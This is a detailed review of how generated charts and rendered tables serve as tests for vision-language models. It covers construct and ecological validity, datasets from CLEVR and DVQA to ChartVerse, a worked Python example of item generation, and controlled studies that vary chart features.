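# Generated Charts and Rendered Tables as Tests for Vision-Language Models: Control, Answer Certainty and Realism

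## What is a generated visual test, and what would make it valid?

A generated visual test is a set of images drawn by a computer program, which also supplies a question and a correct answer for each image. Researchers use such tests to measure how well vision-language models (AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text) can read charts, tables and scenes. The alternative is to gather existing images and pay people to write questions about them. Most of the argument about generated tests is over whether a good score is evidence that a model can also read images the program did not draw.

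Three images help illustrate the question. The first is a bar chart from a test. A script picked the bar heights and colours at random and took the labels from a list of common English nouns, so the chart appears to show the accuracy of an algorithm called "vice" on a dataset called "fear". The second is a bar chart from a news site, with a headline, a source line and an arrow pointing at one bar. The third is a photograph of a street with a fire hydrant in it.

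A vision-language model starts in the same way with all three. In one common design, described in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a learned mapping converts those into something a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The work required depends on the question. In an example from *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018), a test made of scripted bar charts, a reader who wants the accuracy of "vice" on "fear" has to look up which colour and hatching stand for "fear", find the bars for "vice", compare the right bar with the axis and, if it stops between two ticks, estimate. The paper points out that a colour has no fixed meaning in a chart, so shuffling the colours in the legend changes the information the chart carries. Repainting the hydrant in the street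 would affect only questions about the hydrant. The news chart requires the same look-up as the scripted one, and the reader also has to deal with whatever its designer added.

### The four parts of a test item

Each item in such a test consists of an image, a question, a ground truth (the answer used to mark the model's reply) and a marking rule. The three images differ most in where the ground truth comes from. The script sets the height of the bar, so the answer is known before the chart is drawn. For the news chart, a person has to read the answer off the image or find the underlying table, which is not always available. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) gathered charts from four websites and could get the underlying data from only three. The street image has no underlying table, so its ground truth is whatever the annotators settle on.

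Marking rules also vary. The most common is exact match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing tests for language models and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the marking. Other test-makers accept a number within a set margin or use a second model to mark answers. *CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), a test built on charts from scientific papers, used OpenAI's GPT-4o because people can type the same Greek letter or subscript in several ways. Its marks agreed with human marks on 98.5% of the 400 questions compared.

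### Two meanings of "natural image"

Papers use "natural" in two senses when they describe images. Kafle and colleagues contrast "natural images", meaning photographs, with bar charts. *VL-GLUE* (Sampat, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) similarly puts synthetic images, natural images (everyday indoor and outdoor scenes) and charts in separate tasks. Wang and colleagues, however, call their charts "natural" because scientists made them for real papers, yet in the same article they list "natural images" among the figures that are not charts. A claim that models do worse on natural images could therefore refer to photographs of everyday scenes or to charts made for publication, and evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

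In this report, a photograph is a camera image of a scene. A collected chart or table image is one that somebody made for another purpose and test-makers later gathered. A generated chart is one that a program draws for a test or a training set, from data the program holds. A rendered table is an image that a program makes by displaying structured table text, such as HTML or LaTeX, and capturing the result.

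Collected charts differ from generated ones in their purpose. Plotting software presumably drew nearly all the collected charts in CharXiv, and a scientist's plotting script need not differ much from a test-maker's, but the scientist wanted to inform a reader. A chart can also show real data and still count as generated. In *PlotQA*, Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) took data on fertility, rainfall and diesel prices from the World Bank and similar sources, but drew the plots with their own software for the test.

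### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. We cannot observe "chart understanding" directly either, so we also have to infer it from test results.

Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. In *CLEVR*, a test made of rendered 3D shapes, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2017) worry that models do something similar. A model may correctly answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" only because people tend to ask that question about snowy pictures. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that bypasses the ability under test. Shortcuts are hard to remove even with full control of the images. A model that saw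 only the questions got 46.8% of the CLEVR answers right, against 92.6% for people who could also see the pictures. This does not invalidate the test, but a score in the forties is no evidence of vision.

One way psychologists check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Scores on a test should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. Rankings on two benchmarks for the same capability were often no closer than rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, brought rankings closer together than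 a shared subject did. One widely reported test of social bias ranked models much as the reasoning tests did. The study used broad labels such as reasoning, knowledge and bias, so it doesn't show that chart tests have the same problem, but two yes/no chart tests could agree with each other because both are yes/no.

According to Desai and colleagues, few benchmarks, if any, have been through a check like this. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles in their review offered some evidence of construct validity. The two claims are compatible because the review counted, for example, arguments that the tasks are realistic, which are much weaker evidence than a comparison with other tests.

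### Ecological validity, and why it can come apart

Ecological validity concerns whether a test's images, questions and conditions resemble those of real use, so that its results hold there. This definition combines two properties that researchers who assess patients treat separately. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, distinguishes how closely a test resembles everyday demands, which is a matter of judgement, from how well its results predict everyday behaviour, which researchers can measure. Resemblance is a reason to expect prediction but does not guarantee it. A plain scripted chart that looks nothing like a newspaper's might still rank models in the same order as newspaper charts would, while a convincing imitation might not.

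A test can have either kind of validity without the other. If a set of scripted bar charts has random colours and labels and as many "yes" answers as "no", a model cannot do well by favouring one answer. A high score is then decent evidence that the model can compare bars in tidy charts, but it doesn't show whether the model could cope with the arrow and the headline on the news site. The first version of the VQA dataset, a large collection of questions about photographs, had realistic images. But Kafle and colleagues note that its language bias was so strong that a model could answer many of the questions correctly without the image.

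Construct validity and ecological validity can overlap, depending on what the score is claimed to measure. If the makers of the scripted set claim to measure "comparing bars in simple charts", the missing variety weakens only ecological validity. If they claim to measure "chart understanding", it also weakens construct validity, because the set leaves out much of that ability. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity. Separating the two is still useful for generated images, because control over the image directly helps construct validity but does little for ecological validity.

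"Realistic" is too vague a word to describe a test's ecological validity. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) reports a scheme from psychology that divides ecological validity into three parts: the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. For visual tests, these become the image, the question and the conditions of use.

Most critics of generated tests focus on the image. *VQA and Visual Reasoning (2022)*, an overview of the field, notes that computer-generated images do not always reflect the lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of real-world images.

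Questions about real images can still be artificial. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) give the VQA dataset as an example in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. The dataset was partly inspired by the goal of helping blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were instructed to stump "a smart robot". Templates can also produce unnatural wording. When Methani and colleagues put real variable names into their question templates, they got sentences about "the race of the students(%) of Asian", and annotators had to reword templates and variable names by hand.

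Conditions of use cover everything around the image and the question, including the size of the picture, the text that comes with it and whether the user can ask again. A test built from collected charts can still differ from real use in these conditions. Wang and colleagues wrote their questions so that a model needs neither the caption nor the paragraphs that discuss the figure, whereas a scientist reading the paper has both. They also resized every figure to 1,024 pixels on its longer side and dropped the blurry ones. In one version of their test, Masry and colleagues also gave the model the chart's data table, which they acknowledge is unavailable in most real situations.

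### The older dispute in vision science

Neuroscientists were debating artificial and natural stimuli long before anyone tested a vision-language model. Much of what they know about early vision comes from simple artificial patterns such as the Gabor patch, a blurred disc of stripes whose orientation, contrast and spacing the experimenter can set exactly. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that such patterns might not be enough and that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain handles what animals see. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon replied in the same issue of the journal with "In praise of artifice". They argued that natural images are poor tools for working out what the visual system computes, because too much varies in them at once, and should be used to test models built with artificial stimuli. Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues (2022),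 in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, take a similar position on the simplified animations and other stimuli often shown to babies. They accept that simplified stimuli trade ecological validity for control and more precise inference, but say that nobody should dismiss the results on ecological grounds alone.

Holleman and colleagues criticize the term "ecological validity" itself. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for something narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it comes from. In their view, the modern use has become a way to dismiss experiments. They give the example of Edward Thorndike, who studied learning at the end of the nineteenth century by shutting hungry cats in boxes they could open with a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally, and Thorndike complained that Mills never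 said what, concretely, was unfit about the boxes. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to drop "the real world" and name the particular situation to which a result is supposed to apply. That seems right for chart tests. A critic who only calls a chart set "synthetic" has yet to name a flaw that someone can check, such as that none of its charts has a label overlapping a bar, while users' charts often do.

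### History: from drawn charts to collected ones

Tests of this kind began with generated images such as those in CLEVR (2017), which had about a million questions on 100,000 rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Johnson and colleagues, who created CLEVR, warned that accuracy on it was "not an end goal in itself", since a hand-built system could do well on its limited scenes and fail elsewhere, and they wanted people to use it alongside other datasets. Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to charts in *FigureQA*, with yes/no questions from 15 templates. They acknowledged that their figures might lack the richness of those "in the wild", but they gained control over difficulty and reliable answers. DVQA (2018) added questions whose answers are words or numbers in the chart. PlotQA was partly realistic, with real data and 74 templates distilled from 7,000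 questions by crowd workers.

Researchers moved to collected charts because they were dissatisfied with all three chart tests. Masry and colleagues argued in ChartQA (2022) that the templated questions sounded unnatural, that charts from a single plotting tool did not reflect the styles people meet, and that most of the datasets drew their answers from a small fixed vocabulary. Two years later Wang and colleagues found ChartQA itself too uniform, because each of its four source websites has a house style. They also worried that developers were training open models on the training sets of these tests. They took 174 questions from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA and wrote new ones about the same charts. One open model, SPHINX V2, scored 63.2% on the original questions and 28.7% on the new ones. Because the charts were identical, their appearance cannot explain the drop, which points to the questions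 and to what the model had seen in training.

ChartMuseum (2025) continued with collected charts and questions written by people. The shift has made benchmarks much smaller. PlotQA used software to generate 224,377 plots and 28.9 million questions, while CharXiv, whose charts graduate students picked by hand, has 2,323 charts and 11,615 questions.

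## How does code produce a chart, a question and its answer?

A generator starts from a table of numbers. It draws the table as a chart, puts some of the table's labels into a question and computes the answer from the table's values. The model under test gets the chart and the question but not the table. The short Python program below does this for the quarterly sales of two products, A and B, using Matplotlib, a common plotting library.

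### A worked example

```python
import random
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

rng = random.Random(seed)        # seed is any whole number
quarters = ["Q1", "Q2", "Q3", "Q4"]
table = {p: [rng.randint(20, 80) for _ in quarters] for p in ("A", "B")}

pos = range(len(quarters))
plt.bar([i - 0.2 for i in pos], table["A"], width=0.4, label="A")
plt.bar([i + 0.2 for i in pos], table["B"], width=0.4, label="B")
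plt.xticks(pos, quarters)
plt.ylabel("Units sold")
plt.legend()
plt.savefig("item.png", dpi=100)

high, low, q = "B", "A", "Q3"
i = quarters.index(q)
question = f"By how much did {high} exceed {low} in {q}?"
answer = table[high][i] - table[low][i]
```

The seed sets the starting point of the random-number generator. The same seed always gives the same table, so anyone with the script can reproduce the item. Suppose one seed gives these values:

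| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 55 | 38 | 61 |
| B | 47 | 49 | 63 | 58 |

The last line of the program computes 63 − 38 = 25, and that is the ground truth.

The question is a template with slots for two products and a quarter. A sold more than B in Q2, so filling the same template with "Q2" would produce a question about a lead that B did not have, and the program would return −6. A well-designed generator checks the table first and fills the template only where it applies.

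The item still needs a marking rule. *ChartProbe* (2026), a test that fills a fixed bank of templates from the table behind each chart, accepts any number within 5% of the ground truth. Here that range is 23.75 to 26.25, so a reader who misjudges one bar by one unit passes, and one who is off by two units fails.

Each visual choice is a line or an argument in the script, so a researcher can change one and leave the others alone:

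| Setting | Example of a change | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Data | B's Q3 value drops from 63 to 45 | Recomputed: 7 |
| Chart type | Two lines instead of eight bars | Still 25 |
| Colours | Two similar blues instead of blue and orange | Still 25 |
| Label density | The value printed above each bar | Still 25 |
| Resolution | 50 dots per inch instead of 100 | Still 25 |

A change to the chart can alter the task without altering the answer. If values are printed above the bars, a model can read "63" and "38" as text and ignore the axis. At Matplotlib's default figure size, lowering the resolution from 100 to 50 dots per inch shrinks one unit of sales from between five and six pixels tall to fewer than three. Changing one value can also rescale the other bars, because Matplotlib fits the vertical axis to the data. When B's Q3 value drops to 45, all the other bars grow by about 3% unless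 the script sets the axis limits.

The program also computes the position of every element it draws. Kahou and colleagues modified the plotting library Bokeh so that it saved a bounding box for every bar, tick and legend entry in FigureQA. *ChartProbe* uses such boxes for questions that require a model to locate an element.

### Hand-written templates

In the early sets, people wrote the plotting code and the question templates, and random numbers supplied the data. Kahou and colleagues drew these numbers within set limits and gave them common shapes: flat, sloping or bell-shaped for bars, and straight, noisy or quadratic for lines. Their program put the legend inside or outside the plot with equal probability, then counted the occupied cells in a three-by-three grid to find the spot where the legend would hide the least.

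Template writers have to define vague words. FigureQA includes questions about which line is "smoothest", so Kahou and colleagues needed a formula for roughness. They took the slope between each pair of neighbouring points and added up the absolute changes from one slope to the next. If the worked example were a line chart, A's slopes would be 13, −17 and 23, which gives a roughness of 30 + 40 = 70. B's would be 2, 14 and −5, which gives 12 + 19 = 31, so B is smoother. The formula gives an exact answer, but a person judging by eye may sometimes disagree.

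Since the same few lines of code compute every answer, dataset makers check the templates and the balance of answers rather than each answer. Few bar charts are stacked, for instance, so Kafle and colleagues randomly deleted questions such as "Does the chart contain stacked bars?" from DVQA until the yes and no answers were even. They also built a harder test set whose labels came from 500 words that never appeared in the training charts.

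This family gives the most control but the least meaningful charts and questions. DVQA's random nouns lead to questions such as "Did the item month sold less units than reason?", which the survey *Chart Question Answering* (2022) cites as meaningless. According to the survey, the early datasets also plotted data without regard to its type, which led to poorly designed charts.

PlotQA uses real data covering 841 variables, so the labels in each chart belong together. But a script randomly chose the grid lines, font size, tick notation, line style, markers, legend position, and colours from a set of 73, so the designs were limited to the options Methani and colleagues had included.

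### Real tables and scripted flaws

In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) built Misviz-synth, a set of 57,665 charts for training and testing programs that detect misleading charts. The question for every chart is which design flaw it has, if any, and the ground truth is the name of the flaw. They cover 12 flaws, which they call "misleaders", such as a vertical axis that does not start at zero.

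The data come from Our World in Data, an open site with tables on subjects such as health, education and the economy. A script needs to know what a table's columns contain to plot it sensibly, so the first step gives each column a primary type (dates, categories or numbers). It may add secondary types, such as country names or numbers that sum to 100. The types, ten in all, determine which charts are possible; a line chart, for example, needs dates.

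The script then picks a column of numbers and a natural key, the column or columns that identify each row. In one example from the paper, the numbers are win ratios and the key is football club plus year. Plotting every club in every year would clutter the chart, so the script fixes the year at 2021 and compares the clubs.

In the second step, a hand-written plotting function draws the chart. Each workable pair of chart type and flaw has its own function, and each misleading chart gets exactly one flaw. For the two-product table, the function for bar charts with a truncated axis might start the vertical axis at 30. A's Q3 bar would then be less than a quarter as tall as B's, although A sold about three fifths as many units. The ground truth would be "truncated axis" because that function drew the chart. The program also saves the order, label and relative position of every tick, so a simple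 rule can detect uneven labels on evenly spaced ticks, such as 10, 20, 40 and 45.

Labelling by function avoids disagreement between annotators. Tonglet and colleagues also collected 2,604 charts in a set called Misviz and hired people with PhDs to label some of them. The annotators agreed only moderately on which flaws a chart had, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement). The function's label can still be just one of two reasonable choices. For example, dates that run backwards could count as an inverted axis or as items in the wrong order.

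Compared with the early sets, Misviz-synth has sensible titles and labels, and the script varies the fonts, backgrounds, tick shapes, bar order and many other features. It lacks charts with several flaws or several panels, and it has no 3D pie charts because Matplotlib cannot draw them. Its mix of flaws also differs from that of the collected charts. Bars or slices whose sizes do not match their printed values appear in 33% of the collected charts and 6% of the generated ones, while inverted axes appear in 1% of the collected charts and 12% of the generated ones. The generator presumably applies whichever flaws a table allows, while people make some mistakes much more often than others.

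### Plotting code written by language models

Writing each of those plotting functions by hand limits the number of designs, but a language model can write them instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, did this for CRBench, which tests whether models can estimate values from charts that have no numbers printed on the data.

Zhang and colleagues started with a small set of plotting scripts and expanded it with two techniques from language-model training. In Self-Instruct, a model reads some examples and writes similar ones. In Evol-Instruct, it rewrites an existing example to make it more complex. The procedure comes partly from *Distill Visual Chart Reasoning Ability from LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), in which four preset directions steer the rewriting. When a script crashes, a language model tries to repair it. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that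 scripts may not print values on the data points. A multimodal model checked how the images looked, and then people reviewed all the images, questions and answers. This produced 2,101 question-answer pairs on generated charts, and the team added 352 on collected charts.

The script still contains the plotted numbers, as in the worked example, but there may be no template to compute an answer from them. In the *Distill* procedure, a language model reads the code and writes both the question and the answer. Given the two-product script, it would write "25" itself, perhaps without running any subtraction. The chart matches its data exactly, but the answer can be wrong if the model misreads the code or miscalculates. Human reviewers therefore have more to check than they would with templates, and the need for their review also keeps the test small.

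This makes the charts more varied in both design and subject. CRBench covers seven chart types, including radar, box and combination charts, and 38 topics. *SBS Figures* (2024) uses a language model to invent the data and prewritten plotting code with randomized components to draw it, which keeps the variety of topics without the risk of faulty code. In the worked example, A and B might become two brands of oat milk, but the bars would look the same as before.

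### Collected charts rebuilt as code

Charts that a language model invents may not resemble the ones people make. *ChartGen* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from 13,000 collected charts in ChartQA. A vision-language model wrote Python code to redraw each one. A second model, specialized in code, then rewrote each script about 20 times in sequence, following instructions to change the plotting library, chart type, data, topic or style. This produced 222,500 pairs of image and code, with 27 chart types and 11 plotting libraries.

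The redrawings are only approximate, but this does not affect the ground truth, because the original chart is no longer used once the code exists. If the first model misread A's Q3 sales as 40, the new script would draw a bar of height 40, and 40 would be the right answer for the new chart.

ChartGen's answers are less certain than those in the worked example, where the table came first and everything else came from it. In ChartGen, the code model extracts the data from the finished script, and another language model writes questions and answers from the script, the extracted table and a written summary. The automatic filters remove scripts that do not run and duplicate charts, but they would not catch a wrong answer.

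*ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to 150,000 starting charts and 1.5 million generated ones, and added a check for visual defects. About 77% of the rewritten scripts ran. A vision-language model then checked the images for defects such as overlapping text and cropped labels, and flagged 36.5% of them. To test this filter, people inspected 3,157 charts and found problems that affected readability in 14.9% of charts before filtering and 5.9% after. But the filter flagged more than twice the share of charts that people found fault with, so it must also have removed many good ones. Crowded charts were probably over-represented among these, and a realistic test should include some crowded charts.

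ChartNet has two sets of questions and produces their answers in different ways. For the main set, a model writes a complex question about each chart, and a language model that cannot see images answers it from a written description. For a separate set about where things are in the image, a program fills templates with positions taken from the plotting code, much as the early sets did. Code produces the answers only in this second set, although the label "generated by code" fits both.

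The evidence on how much diversity rewriting adds is mixed. Kondic and colleagues compared ChartGen with its ChartQA starting charts on two measures. The first was the spread of the charts in the feature space of CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. This spread rose from 0.24 to 0.38, while the second measure, the variety of colours, hardly changed, from 2.03 to 2.06. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChartVerse*, computed measures with the same names and found a smaller difference in spread, with 0.39 for ChartGen against 0.37 for ChartQA. They also found that ChartGen's colours were less varied, at 1.31 against 2.03. Rewriting does add chart types, since ChartQA has only bar, line and pie charts, but the other gains seem to depend on who measures them and on which sample. Neither measure shows whether the new charts resemble ones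 that people make.

Other researchers stay closer to their source charts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAnchor*, rebuilt 1,535 charts from PlotQA, DVQA, FigureQA and a fourth dataset. These datasets include the charts' data, so the new scripts could use the recorded values instead of a model's guesses from the images. The scripts then varied colours, markers, scales, legends and fonts. Two reviewers judged each chart independently, and a third settled disagreements. *CharTool* (2026) describes a library of scripts that a model wrote to reproduce real charts, with people comparing the results with the originals. It also includes charts from scientific papers, on the grounds that charts drawn by code are often less varied and of lower visual quality than real ones. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, rebuild charts as code so they can change the data while keeping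 the question fixed, and they run code to recompute each answer.

### Synthesis from scratch, answer first

Liu and colleagues objected that most existing generated charts were too simple and that language models had written many of the answers. They built a training set, ChartVerse, using a measure of chart complexity, a model that generates complex charts, and a procedure that determines the answer before the question is written. A test-maker could build items in the same way.

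The measure, *rollout posterior entropy*, rests on the idea that a simple chart can be redrawn in only one way, whereas attempts to redraw a complicated one will differ. Liu and colleagues gave each chart to a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, and had it write plotting code eight times, with the randomness setting high enough for the attempts to vary. They ran the scripts and kept the images from the K scripts that worked. CLIP turned each image into a list of numbers. From these they computed:

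1. the difference between each image's list and the average list, to isolate what varies;
2. a K-by-K matrix comparing every pair of images on those differences;
3. the singular values of that matrix, which show how the variation divides among independent directions, rescaled into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1;
4. the entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if all the variation lies in one direction and highest if it is spread evenly;
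5. the final score, S / K. Dividing by K is meant to raise the score of charts whose redrawing scripts often crash.

Liu and colleagues kept charts that scored at least 0.4.

Liu and colleagues cannot have used exactly the formula they printed. Subtracting the average leaves at most K − 1 directions of variation, so S cannot exceed log(K − 1). For any K up to eight, S / K then stays below 0.28 with natural logarithms and never passes 0.40 with logarithms to base 2, yet the reported average for the finished dataset is 0.44. The formula also ignores the size of the differences. Because the shares always add up to 1, eight redrawings that barely differ can score as high as eight that look nothing alike. The measure they actually used seems to track difficulty, since a separate model failed more often on charts chosen this way than on charts chosen by a model's judgement of complexity or by the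 density of the plotting code. But the 0.4 threshold probably won't work for anyone who rebuilds the measure from the paper.

The score also depends on the model that does the redrawing. On the same 10,000 charts, the average was 0.41 with the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.32 with an 8-billion-parameter one, which redrew charts more consistently. Liu and colleagues chose the small model partly because its scores were more spread out. Since the score measures how hard a chart is for a particular model, their term "intrinsic" complexity is somewhat too strong.

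To get new complex charts, Liu and colleagues first selected charts from existing datasets that passed the threshold, and had a large commercial model write code for them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter code model, the chart coder, on the roughly 60,000 scripts that ran. It receives only a short general instruction, with no chart or script to imitate. They sampled two million scripts from it and kept those that ran and whose charts scored at least 0.4 and did not look too similar to the starting charts. They retrained the coder on these scripts and repeated the procedure. The final coder produced a million scripts, of which 700,000 passed the complexity filter.

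The coder generates charts from scratch, but its training used existing charts. About 91% of its first training charts came from sets of generated charts, counting PlotQA, and only 9% from ChartQA. A quarter came from ChartGen, whose charts derive from ChartQA's.

The "truth-anchored" step then produces the questions. It reverses the usual order, in which a model writes a question and afterwards tries to answer it:

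1. A language model reads the plotting code and writes a second script that calculates something from the data. Its instructions ask for a calculation of several steps that combines at least three lists of data, and at least two panels if the chart has several.
2. A computer runs the script, and the single value it prints becomes the ground truth.
3. The language model reads both scripts and writes the question that the calculation answers. It must express the purpose of the calculation and not list its operations.
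4. The language model receives the question and the plotting code, without the second script, and answers. The item survives only if this answer matches the printed value.
5. A vision-language model tries the question three times from the image. The item survives only if the model fails once or twice, since three successes suggest that the question is too easy and three failures that it may be impossible.

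For the two-product table, the second script might find the quarter when B outsold A by the most and print A's share of that quarter's combined sales, which is 38 / (38 + 63), or 37.6%. The question could be "In the quarter of B's biggest lead, what share of combined sales did A have?"

Running the script removes arithmetic errors from the answer, so the main remaining risk is that the answer doesn't match the question. Step 4 is meant to catch this. If the question above had said only "in B's best quarter", a solver might reasonably have wondered whether "best" meant highest sales or biggest lead. Step 4 would not catch this ambiguity, because both readings give Q3 in this table. The same language model writes and checks the questions, so an odd reading that it makes both times will also go undetected.

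Steps 1 to 4 don't use the image. If one label covers another in the chart, both are still legible in the code, so only step 5 could reveal the overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which "element" best balances power, temperature stability and complexity across three panels. The model's written reasoning mentions that the temperature panel is about compounds and that there may be a mix-up, but then continues as if the letters A to F meant the same things in every panel.

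The method also restricts what a question can be about, since the answer must be a number or category that a script can print. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out qualitative readings of a chart, such as what its overall shape suggests.

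## What can be learned by changing one feature at a time?

A generator can change one setting while keeping the data and the question the same, so a researcher can raise a feature, such as the number of lines, in steps and plot a model's accuracy at each step. If nothing else changed, the feature explains any change in accuracy.

In the example of products A and B, the question was by how much B exceeded A in Q3. A script can add a third product to that table, then a fourth, and so on up to a ninth, while the question and the answer, 25, stay the same. One chart per step would be too little evidence, so the script repeats the series for perhaps 100 seeds. Even then, at an accuracy near 80%, chance alone can move the score by about 8 points either way. Using the same 100 tables at every step helps, because a table that happens to be hard is then hard throughout, and its difficulty mostly cancels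 out of the comparison.

Researchers cannot change one feature at a time in collected charts, because each chart exists in only one version unless somebody rebuilds it as code first, as Jiang and colleagues do. Comparing charts grouped by number of lines does not isolate the effect of that number, because charts with nine lines also tend to have longer legends, smaller labels and more similar colours, and people probably ask different questions about them. Some features also hardly occur. For *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025), one of the researchers labelled 1,250 test questions from ChartQA by how the relevant data were drawn. Most of the charts used length or position. None used shade to show a quantity, as a heatmap does, and none used marker shape to represent data. Statistical adjustment cannot recover the effect of a feature that is missing from the data.

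### More distributions in one image

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, ran a study of this kind before they collected their own charts. They had found that a model could answer most ChartQA questions from the text in the charts, and wanted plots with nothing written in them to copy. Their scripts drew five types of plot, with 13 questions:

| Plot | Which distribution or series… |
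|---|---|
| Histogram | leans left, leans right, is flat, or is bell-shaped? |
| Density curve | has one, two, or three peaks? |
| Line chart | is the most volatile, or the most stable? |
| Scatterplot | is the most tightly clustered, or the least? |
| Violin plot | has the largest range, or the smallest? |

The controlled feature was the number of distributions in the image, from three to nine. The script either overlaid them on the same axes or gave each its own panel. It first chose which distributions would have the property in question, then drew the others without it. Tang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 100 examples of each question. Two team members who had not built the plots answered 1,560 items, 20 for each question in each layout at three sizes (three, six and nine distributions, or four, six and nine for histograms).

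On histograms, the model's accuracy fell steadily in both layouts as the number of distributions grew, while the people's accuracy hardly changed. On the other four plot types, the model's accuracy tended either to fall or to level off, at or below the human level, while the people's accuracy generally stayed perfect. The steady decline was therefore found mainly on histograms, and in a single model.

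The human scores show that the crowded plots were still readable, but not why the model's performance declined. Tang and colleagues conclude that models' visual reasoning abilities "degrade with complexity", but adding distributions changes the task as well as the picture. Someone asked to list every left-leaning histogram has to judge all of them. If a model misjudged 5% of histograms however crowded the image was, it would get the whole list right 86% of the time with three histograms (0.95³) and 63% of the time with nine (0.95⁹). The curve would fall steadily even though no single judgement had become harder. Guessing has a smaller effect in the same direction, since a blind guess at the most volatile line succeeds one time in three with three lines and one time in nine with nine.

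The flat human curve and the falling model curve show that the model misjudged shapes more often than people did. Testing whether crowding makes each judgement worse requires a different design.

One option is to give the model the same item as text instead of an image. Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, using a script that supplied generated tables as either images or LaTeX code. The task was to read out every number between two cells, row by row. They trained a model with an 8-billion-parameter language component on 80,000 short examples of 5 to 10 numbers, then tested it on runs of 25 to 30. The model got 80% of the long runs completely right when trained and tested on text, but only 20% when trained and tested on images. The text and image runs were equally long, so length alone cannot explain the gap.

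The gap is smaller when measured per number. If errors fall independently, 80% accuracy on runs of that length means about one wrong number in 120, and 20% means about one in 18. Counting a run as correct only when every number is right turns a difference of roughly five errors per hundred numbers into a gap of 60 percentage points. A test-maker could make a similar comparison for the histograms by listing the height of every bar as text.

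The other option is to ask about one panel and add unrelated panels. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Visual Agent*, placed the same target plot in images with one, two, four and six panels, filled the other panels with random charts and kept the question the same. This is closer to the ideal experiment than the histogram study, which drew new data for every example. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-VL, an open model, on about 1,000 examples.

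| Panels in the image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 88.5 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| Reasoning step by step first | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Able to zoom in | 89.7 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.5 |

The decline is modest, at 5.4 points when the model answers at once and 2.6 when it reasons first. Even here, adding panels changes two things at once, since it adds distractions and leaves the target plot a smaller share of the image. A stricter test would add panels while enlarging the canvas to keep the target the same size in pixels, and would separately shrink the target with no other panels around it.

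### One scatterplot in fifteen designs

A researcher can also vary features that should not affect the answer. For example, three clusters of points remain three clusters on a dark background. In *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, a study from the company Feedzai, Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues drew 115 sets of points, with up to six clusters each, in 15 designs. One design was the plotting library's default, and the other 14 changed the shape of the image, the colours, the opacity or size of the points, the theme, or which parts of the chart were visible. In the summer of 2025, ten commercial models from OpenAI and Google each did five tasks on every plot, with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with several. This took 258,750 requests and cost about $666.

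Averaged over all models and prompts, cluster-counting accuracy was 66.9% for the default design. It fell to 62.3% for very wide images (21:9) and to 62.0% when the points had random colours (p below 0.001 for both). Half-transparent points raised it to 69.4%, and moderately wide images (16:9) lowered it to 64.5%. The evidence for these two smaller effects is weak because each has a p-value of about 0.03, and one such result is not surprising when 14 designs are compared against the default. Design as a whole explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

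An average over ten models can hide what happens to one of them. Taking away a plot's axes should not change the number of clusters in it. But the best model, OpenAI's o3, given several worked examples, counted the clusters correctly in 114 of 115 default plots (99.1%) and in 104 of 115 plots that showed only the points (90.4%).

Changing the question made a much larger difference than changing the design. Several models counted clusters well, but none found more than 25% of the clusters when it had to mark their centres or draw boxes around them. The criteria were strict, requiring a centre to lie within 10 pixels of the true one and a box to have an overlap score of at least 0.75 with the true box, where 1 is a perfect match. Lowering the overlap requirement to 0.5 raised o3's share to about 50%. Palmeiro and colleagues also found that, on average, a model gave the same number of clusters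 when counting them as when locating them for only 61.4% of plots. A correct count is therefore poor evidence that a model can locate the clusters.

### Length, area or shade

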